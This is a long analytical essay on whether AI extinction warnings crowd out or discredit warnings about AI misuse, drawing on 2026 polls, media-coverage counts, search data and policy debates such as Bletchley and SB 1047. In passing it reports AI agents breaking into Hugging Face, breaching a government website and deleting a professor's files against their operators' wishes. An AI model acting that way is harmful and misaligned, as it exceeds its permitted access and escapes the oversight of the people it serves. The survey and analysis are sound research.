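In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of Americans asked to choose between the two dangers were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it, and 12% gave no opinion. Misuse led by 19 points even though the survey followed a run of public warnings about rogue agents, which suggests that attention to loss of control does not push misuse out of people's minds.

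The question compares the two worries but doesn't measure how strong either one is. In the same survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since that 73% and the 52% who chose misuse add up to 125%, at least a quarter of Americans must have chosen misuse as the bigger worry while also being concerned about survival.

Quinnipiac's question also lumps together everything people might do with AI, from phone fraud to engineered viruses. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about hacking specifically in a poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) led with the general finding, while 960 WELI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems. Fewer people,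 65%, feared large job losses, which are usually the public's most common complaint about AI.

It isn't clear whom those 73% imagined doing the hacking. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and criminals had been using AI for break-ins since at least the previous year. Respondents could have had either in mind, so the answer shows that warnings about AI and hacking are widely believed, but not which kind of warning persuaded people.

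An earlier survey gave people a longer list. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,099 adult citizens online from 31 March to 2 April, and each of them rated ten outcomes picked at random from 15. The share who were very concerned was:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
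| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Help for criminal activities | 39% | 69% |
| End of the human race (a separate question to everyone) | 18% | 45% |

Misuse items appear both at the top of this table and near the bottom. People have seen deepfakes for themselves, while 18% answered "not sure" about crime. Less human oversight sounds like loss of control, but many respondents may have pictured a computer rejecting their loan application. Depending on the rows chosen, the table could be used to argue that the public fears misuse more, or less, than AI acting alone.

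### From 27% to 73%

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. In June, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% thought extinction likely. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll for *Politico* in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

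| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April, 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Public First for *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
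| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Some of the difference between 45% and 73% may well be a real rise in fear of extinction, given what happened in the six months between the polls. But the polls also asked different questions, and a threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents fell in neither camp. People can also be concerned about something they think unlikely, which is one reason The Argument's figure is the lowest.

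Asking the same question repeatedly is a safer way to measure change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The two groups started with similar levels of concern and have heard roughly the same warnings since. The false-alarm effect implies that this repetition should have made liberals harder to alarm. If repetition instead made the warnings more believable, concern should have risen among conservatives too. Politics is the obvious explanation to consider, since President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed fears of extinction, and conservatives are more inclined to believe him.

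### Worried, but not about to vote on it

AI has very low salience, meaning that people rank it low among the issues they care about. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

If 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so but didn't rank AI among their top issues, then only about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI there. So about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top issues, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had hardly any effect on people's priorities.

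Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI salient.

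Polls on whether an AI policy is important don't measure salience, although people often quote them as if they did. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an Associated Press-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, such as the price of groceries. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, mentioned *The Terminator* to the reporters, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

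Few ordinary voters rank autonomous AI risk highly or act on their fear of it, so that fear is unlikely to be taking up much of the attention they might otherwise give to hackers. This may not be true of journalists and legislators, who have to decide what to cover and which hearings to hold.

### Sincere, and not to be trusted

The critics' argument is about credibility, which most poll questions about trust don't quite measure. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. Taken at face value, that result would badly undermine any warning those leaders give.

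The *Politico* poll addressed the credibility of the warnings more directly. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important, so a suspicion like David Sacks's is a minority view. Many Americans must distrust the executives but still think their warnings are sincere.

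That combination matters for spillover because listeners who believe a speaker is sincere have less reason to discount the same company's next warning. The poll had no question about misuse warnings, so it does not show whether the 26% discount those.

No poll appears to have asked Americans the same question about AI companies' leaders before and after September. The closest is Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on a yearly survey with Bentley University. The share who trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. But overall trust was still higher than in 2023 or 2024, and it had risen for two years after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The question is also about businesses in general, so it doesn't measure trust in AI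 companies specifically.

Many Americans also distrust politicians and the government on AI. In the October poll, about half trusted neither party to handle it, and 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it. AP-NORC had found the same disapproval rate two weeks earlier with a different sample. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, published in May, majorities of every age group expressed that doubt. An official who warns about AI-assisted fraud therefore faces a skeptical audience regardless of what Sam Altman has said about extinction.

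### Before and after September

Quinnipiac provides the best comparison across the summer. Its March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, for an earlier release also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did. With samples of that size, a change of less than about five points could easily be chance. The polls therefore show no clear change in this view over a summer that included an AI break-in and a September full of extinction warnings.

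The larger change came in the year before the Hugging Face incident, when the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points from 44% in April 2025. However, the question isn't very sensitive to the events of the autumn, since someone who has just become afraid of rogue AI might still expect AI to be useful in everyday life.

An average can also stay steady while groups move in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults from 5 July to 1 August. Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest was 46%, almost the same as in late 2024, but it had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A warning that frightened one party and annoyed the other could likewise leave a national average unchanged.

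Support for rules was high before September and stayed high. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, found that 65% thought the government had done too little. In April, 75% told YouGov they wanted more regulation. In September, Quinnipiac asked a different question, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down. That figure is higher, but standards are more specific than "regulation", and the American focus groups showed that specific rules appeal to people who dislike regulation in general.

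None of these polls provides two comparable measurements of concern about misuse. YouGov's 69% who were concerned about crime in April is close to the 73% who saw a high risk of hacking in October, but the figures come from different questions and different samples. They support only the conclusion that concern about misuse did not collapse, since a rise or fall of five or even ten points could have gone unnoticed.

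### What a choice is up against

Polls about which rules people support usually have to describe an alternative, and that description can affect the results more than the rule does. The most thorough example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, recruiting them from online panels that anyone can join. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.

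The description of the standards mentioned guardrails against extreme risks and named two: people using AI to create bioweapons, and AI evading human control. Voters worried about only one of these risks would still have picked it, so the result can't show which risk persuaded them, or whether mentioning one made the other less persuasive. To find out, the institute would have had to mention only bioweapons to some voters and only loss of control to others.

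The 78% is also the best result of eight. The institute asked about federal oversight in several ways and reported all of them:

| Question about oversight | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Support or oppose mandatory testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
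| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Hardly anyone in Washington defends having no rules, and the survey's version of that option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Voluntary review is a more realistic alternative to oversight, and it got nearly three times as much support as the no-rules option. The items differ in what they propose as well as in their wording, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point spread. Oversight won on every item, which is more informative than any single percentage.

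Three statements about control drew more agreement than anything in the table: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that the risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. By comparison, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. These results don't necessarily make loss of control the better selling point for a campaign, because people with no firm opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which inflates agreement in agree-or-disagree questions. The statement about Congress also combines a belief with a demand, and respondents could not agree with only one of them.

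The alternative makes an even larger difference when the proposal is to halt AI development. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence outright. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, ran the survey. Other pollsters put a stop or a pause up against something other than a plain "no":

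| What people could choose instead of a halt | Source and date (2026) | For a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the bill | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September | 68% |
| No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 63% |
| Carry on, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | Public First, in The Express Tribune, September | 48% |
| Three other options, including slowing down | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 30% |
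| Mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June | 21% |

The halts are not identical, but within the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is consistent with the lower half of the table. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow development, not stop it. Most people who fear loss of control seem to want much less than MIRI is asking for.

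Sponsors influence results mainly through decisions like these, which require no dishonesty. A group that wants a ban is likely to ask about the ban by itself, while a group that wants standards is likely to list them alongside the two extremes. The AI Policy Institute deserves credit for publishing every question, so anyone can see how much the answers depend on what was asked.

### What national security officials think

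Polls of the public can't show whether talk of extinction has made warnings about misuse less credible to the people who act on them. The best evidence on officials is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 current and former American officials, military officers and technical experts. Nearly half had worked in the Department of Defense, and a fifth in the intelligence agencies.

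Of these respondents, 72% ranked misuse among the top three threats that AI poses to national security, a larger share than for any other threat. 57% expected AI to favor attackers over defenders in cyberspace in the near term, and 52% rated the discovery and weaponizing of software flaws a critical risk. On biological weapons, 33% thought AI already added meaningfully to the danger, and another 37% thought it would within two or three years.

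The respondents did, however, take loss of control seriously. A third expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI in a cyber operation, 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set it up, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and none were highly confident. 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard for AI in cybersecurity.

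Among specialists, too, belief in the danger of rogue AI coexists with belief in the danger of hackers misusing AI. At least as a group, they don't seem to have concluded that people who warn about rogue AI are wrong about hackers, even though extinction warnings ought to have alienated them more than any other audience.

This survey is limited evidence. The institute sought out people with relevant experience, and 93% of them had worked on AI policy or strategy, so officials who think the subject is hype are probably missing. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the project. That might have tilted the questions toward loss of control, but if it did, the finding that misuse ranked first is more convincing.

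The survey is also out of date in one important way. It opened on 30 April, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and closed on 15 July, just before the Hugging Face incident became known. Its respondents had therefore heard a dramatic warning about misuse but had not heard of the most famous example of AI agents acting against their operators' wishes. A later survey might well find that more than a third of respondents expect a permanent loss of control.

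Experts can exaggerate survey findings when they describe them aloud. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the launch event. One of the survey's authors said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the survey's figure was 33%. A biosecurity specialist on the panel said that 70% thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons, but half of that 70% were referring to the next few years. These errors overstated concern about loss of control and misuse, respectively, and an official who later read the actual figures would have had reason to trust both speakers a little less.

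### Why polls can't identify a cause

If a poll found that people who expect AI to cause extinction are also more afraid of hackers, that would not establish that the first fear caused the second. Some people are more anxious about AI in general, as Clearer Thinking's data suggested, and people who follow the news will have heard more about both dangers. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who lost their savings to criminals could become more willing to believe in rogue AI agents.

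The opposite result would be no easier to interpret. If people who expect extinction cared less about hackers, the reason might be that security professionals, who deal with hackers daily and so fear them, happen to be skeptical of extinction.

Comparing polls from before and after a warning removes some of these problems, since both samples include anxious people, but other events can also change opinion between the polls. The extinction warnings of September 2026 coincided with new details about the Hugging Face break-in and a midterm campaign in which data centers were a major issue. Any of these could have caused a jump in concern about misuse that month. If concern had stayed level, the frightening news could have hidden a loss of credibility.

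Interviewing the same people twice is better still, because it shows who changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a June and July survey that repeated some of the questions from February and March, and reports a retention rate of 93%. A third round after September could compare people who had heard the extinction warnings with people who hadn't, though the two groups would still differ in other ways, such as how much attention they pay to the news.

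Pollsters can test for a causal effect, at no extra cost per interview, by varying the order of the questions. They could ask a random half of a national sample about extinction first and hackers second, and ask the other half in reverse order. If people asked about extinction first were less concerned about hackers, that would be evidence of crowding out. The experiment would not test credibility, because the questions don't come from an advocate whose reputation could suffer.

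## How the news covers loss of control and misuse

News editors have limited space and reporters have limited time, so if extinction warnings crowd out misuse warnings, the effect may be easier to find in the news than in voters' opinions. Stories about hackers, fraud and weapons should become scarcer as stories about runaway AI multiply. Researchers have counted news stories, online searches and grants. These counts measure how much attention each danger gets, but not whether anyone believes the warnings.

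### Misuse gets more stories than runaway AI

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 31,252 online articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that described harms and sort those harms into seven categories. It found harms in 12,385 articles. On 300 harms that the researchers had also sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and wrong inclusions.

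In American outlets, 31.1% of the articles covered malicious actors and misuse, a category that includes disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation. AI safety failures and limitations appeared in 20.0%. Economic and environmental harms were the most common category, at 37.3%. An article could count in several categories, so a story about runaway AI could also count under misuse.

Both categories cover more than the two dangers in dispute. The safety failures category includes complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to break. Right-leaning American sites gave misuse the most attention, 43.1% of their articles, but some of those articles were about the government using AI to push a "leftist agenda". Left-leaning sites expressed concern about far-right propaganda, and very few of their articles mentioned terrorists asking AI about biological weapons.

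If the two subjects compete, countries whose outlets write more about safety failures should write less about misuse. The United States fits this pattern, with the second-highest share for safety failures and the lowest for misuse. Israel had the highest share for safety failures (21.4%) but ranked third of six for misuse. Six countries are too few to show whether the subjects compete, and they differ in many other ways. A better test would compare the months before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, but Allaham and colleagues report the whole period together.

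Extinction gets little coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, found existential risks in 7.24% of articles, compared with 50.6% for societal risks and 32.9% for legal and rights-related ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American daily newspapers and found they emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future.

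Business coverage of AI probably takes more news space from misuse than coverage of extinction does. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a review of 30 studies found that most coverage of AI was positive and treated it as an economic story.

### What happened in 2026

The most recent count, Sanchis's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), covers 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 by 500 outlets in 45 markets. Sanchis did the analysis for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. Opportunities made up 67% of the mentions of AI's opportunities and risks, down from 72% in 2025. In 2026, cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook loss of human oversight, which had been the leading risk in 2025.

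Loss of oversight led the coverage for a year, but cybercrime still overtook it. Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview may explain some of the change, though Sanchis doesn't test this. She also doesn't explain how CARMA sorted the articles, and her rankings don't quite agree. Autonomous weapons passed loss of oversight in the ranking of risks, but they accounted for only 8% of the reasons the media gave for distrusting AI, compared with 13% for loss of oversight.

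Her count ends just before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the following months, which included September's extinction warnings. Many September headlines were about doomsday, but headlines alone can't show whether stories about criminals became rarer or continued to run alongside the doomsday stories.

Databases of AI incidents are more up to date, but they mostly count events, not articles. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, wrote that reports to the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Reported harms therefore kept growing through the first years of extinction warnings, though this could reflect wider use of AI as much as journalists' choices. In the database's roundup for February to April 2026, deepfake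 scams remained prominent and there was a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents (AI Incident Database, 2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger database called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. According to the monitor, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Of seventeen entries from 9 and 10 November, four were about fraud or hacking by people using AI, three were about jobs, and two involved AI agents that did something nobody had asked for. One agent breached an Australian government website, and the other deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

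A theme's share of news coverage can fall even as the number of stories about it rises, so shares can mislead in a dispute about whether coverage of one AI risk crowds out coverage of another. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks whether each theme's share is growing or shrinking. If cyberattack stories rose from 100 to 150 while all incident stories rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the cyberattack share would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

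### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance tested whether attention to extinction from AI had taken attention and money from current harms, using search interest, Twitter followers, grants, new policies and a comparison with environmentalism. The author, who admitted to being closer to the extinction camp, posted the results on a forum for effective altruists, where concern about extinction is common.

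The search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics, such as "algorithmic bias", the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the spring of 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news, than between ChatGPT's launch and that spring. But interest in AI as a whole was also growing, so the author built a statistical model to separate the effect of the extinction coverage from that growth.

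In the model, effects were clear for only four of the 14 topics. Each figure in the table shows how many standard deviations searches for a topic changed when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation.

| Topic | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
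| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The author named copyright as the only possible loser, but by the same standard "AI ethics" also lost a little. The model also assumes that no unmeasured influence affects searches for both extinction and the other topic. A television interview in which Bender argued with someone who feared extinction would break that assumption by prompting viewers to search for both.

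As a check, the author tested whether searches about extinction also raised interest in people known for warning about it. The estimated effect was only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, and −0.1 for the researcher Paul Christiano. A model that detects almost no link between extinction searches and interest in Yudkowsky could easily miss a real effect on interest in "algorithmic bias".

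Critics of extinction talk, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring than before. That counts against the idea that extinction talk silenced them, but some new followers may have been more interested in the dispute over extinction than in the harms these critics study.

Grants are harder to explain away. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. The author acknowledged that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement.

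The environmental comparison was inconclusive. Some people who worry about habitat loss complain that climate change gets all the attention, but air pollution has fallen in richer countries during the same decades that climate change became a leading environmental concern.

The analysis is decent evidence against a large and immediate diversion of attention in 2023. It is weaker evidence about misuse, since most of its topics were bias, copyright and the people who study them. Its closest topic to misuse was lethal autonomous weapons, for which the estimate was 0.1 and not clearly different from zero.

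### What people look up

Trippenbach and colleagues also used search data, in their case to argue that extinction warnings had failed to interest the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letter of March 2023, the one-sentence statement and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager.

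Like the polls on salience, this suggests that extinction isn't distracting many people from hackers. But Trippenbach and colleagues don't show searches about AI scams or AI hacking for comparison. A worried person might also search for "will AI kill us" without using the word "extinction". And charts of search trends usually set the highest point to 100, so one tall spike can make everything before it look like zero.

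Trippenbach and colleagues would expect the August rise if anger over a nearer harm creates demand for broader rules. The timing makes the suicide stories a plausible cause, but search data can't show why people searched.

Search data can also be hard to interpret. In 2025, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. People online suggested that a European consultation caused the pattern, but its dates didn't fit well. A commercial analysis that year concluded that Americans worried more about losing control of AI than about losing their jobs to it, but it counted searches such as "is ai legal" as signs of worry, and these could easily come from students researching an essay.

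### How reporters treat the speaker

A newspaper might report every hacking case but remind readers each time that its source has also predicted the end of the world. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, so the best available evidence is a close reading of a few articles.

The most useful example is the Associated Press report that ABC News published on 14 September 2026, because it covers one company's warnings about both loss of control and misuse. It opens with Dario Amodei's prediction about a swarm of AI agents, then reports that Anthropic had blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The article attributes these claims to the company ("Anthropic disclosed", "it said") and quotes no skeptic in that passage. It does not suggest that Amodei's prediction makes the company's account of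 the hackers less reliable.

The article is more cautious about AI acting alone. After describing how models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organizations, it adds that people had disabled some of the guardrails. A reader who trusts the Associated Press would doubt warnings about rogue AI more than warnings about criminals using AI.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covers the reaction after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to the article, many people took this as either a blunder or "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from going public. The article responds that influential figures had been saying much the same for years, and cites Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei. Musk and Amodei run AI companies, so their statements are weak evidence against the marketing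 charge. Hinton's are stronger evidence, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a *Fortune* story about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, opens with the weary line "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Forlini's main complaint is that Coxon doesn't tell people what to do. That complaint fits Witte's account of frightening messages better than it fits a loss of credibility, since a reader could agree with Coxon completely and still make it.

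The doubts in these three articles are about extinction warnings and the people who make them, and don't extend to misuse warnings. Suspicion of the people was already present when ChatGPT was new. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported then that some "doom-mongers" in the industry had a credibility problem because critics thought they were exaggerating the danger to look both powerful and responsible.

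Sometimes an earlier warning even serves as a credential. TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*, a news brief for security professionals, opens with a warning about misuse from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and introduces him as head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The editors evidently didn't expect his title to put readers off. The security press also covers extinction. In September, the trade site SecurityWeek ran the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), with a summary that mentioned the debate over whether they are plausible.

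Commentators were harsher than reporters. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the industry of steering attention toward doomsday, but neither counted news stories.

A proper study would gather every news story about companies' misuse reports and record whether each one mentions extinction and whether it doubts the company's evidence. It could then compare coverage of Anthropic's reports with coverage of those from Microsoft, whose chief executive seldom talks about extinction. If reporters treated the two companies' evidence the same way, the critics' argument would be weaker, at least as it applies to journalists.

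### Coverage and belief

Sanchis also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, so her report allows a rough comparison between media coverage and public fears. The first column of figures shows each reason's share of the media's reasons for distrusting AI. The second shows the percentage of people who called each one a serious risk, and they could choose as many as they liked.

| Risk | Share of media reasons for distrust | People who call it a serious risk |
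|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
| Misinformation, deepfakes or election interference | 19% | 46% |
| Cybercrime, hacking or fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy or more surveillance | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond meaningful human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% |
| Help in making biological, chemical or other dangerous materials | 1% | 22% |

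The two rankings are similar, and loss of oversight comes fifth in both. Sanchis treats this as a sign that media and public concerns are converging, but the similarity doesn't show that coverage creates the public's beliefs. Editors may choose stories their readers already care about, and many people learn about fraud from a relative who lost money.

In the last row, biological and chemical dangers account for 1% of the media's reasons for distrust, yet about one person in five calls them a serious risk. People may be drawing on films, the pandemic or common sense about what AI could teach a terrorist.

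Signs of trust fell from 35% of the emotional content of media coverage of AI in 2025 to 26% in 2026, while the share of people who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%. Sanchis suggests that people were relying on their own experience of using AI. If so, a month of frightening headlines might change what people talk about but have little effect on what they believe.

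The speakers also got more coverage. Anthropic's share of media mentions of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, second only to OpenAI's. Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's public fights with the US government and calls Amodei a credible, independent voice, but her survey didn't ask about him. When it asked whose views on AI people trust, academics came first and chief executives were among the last, although chief executives made up 30% of the commentators in the coverage and academics 14%.

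## Which risks governments acted on, 2023 to 2025

If extinction warnings had made officials stop believing warnings about misuse, governments would probably have left hacking and weapons out of their AI policies after 2023, or dropped the measures they proposed. The first is easy to check because official texts list the risks they are meant to address. The second is harder to check because politicians often have several reasons for rejecting a measure and may not state them all.

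### One sentence at Bletchley

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. In a speech the week before, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons and help criminals launch cyberattacks. He added that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

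Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union then endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration doesn't mention extinction. It attributes the dangers of the most capable models to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called bias, privacy and fairness critically important, but their joint agenda focused mostly on frontier models.

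When warnings about extinction were most prominent, governments named misuse and control in the same sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, with misuse first. The declaration committed them to little beyond research and more meetings. But Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit, and both institutes later tested whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons. Downing Street had listed "existential threats" among AI's risks in May 2023, after Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction warnings therefore probably helped create organizations that did much of their work on misuse.

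President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also addressed both misuse and autonomous AI risk. It required companies to report safety tests of powerful models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control through deception.

### SB 1047 and the charge of science fiction

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's California bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), its developers had to guard against "critical harm," which meant:

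- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
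- other harms of comparable severity.

Much of this list is misuse, and extinction isn't on it, but opponents still said the dangers were imaginary. Some AI investors had dismissed them as "science fiction scenarios", and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) answered that charge in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Andrew Ng, who once led Google Brain, complained of "purely hypothetical risks" in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things".

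Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the charge more carefully. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she described the bill as "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it ignored the demonstrable risks of misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She didn't mention hacking, which the bill covered.

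Supporters had made themselves vulnerable to this charge because one co-sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Wiener wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus, and pointed instead to new pathogens and to cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. Nathan Calvin of the lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without finding the "Terminator" scenarios plausible.

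Opponents treated a bill about weapons and hacking as a bill about killer robots, and its connection to people who had warned of extinction made that easier. This is the best example from these years of the spillover that critics of extinction talk predict. But Lofgren also wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped make weapons. That objection is to the misuse warning itself, so someone who had never mentioned extinction would have faced it too.

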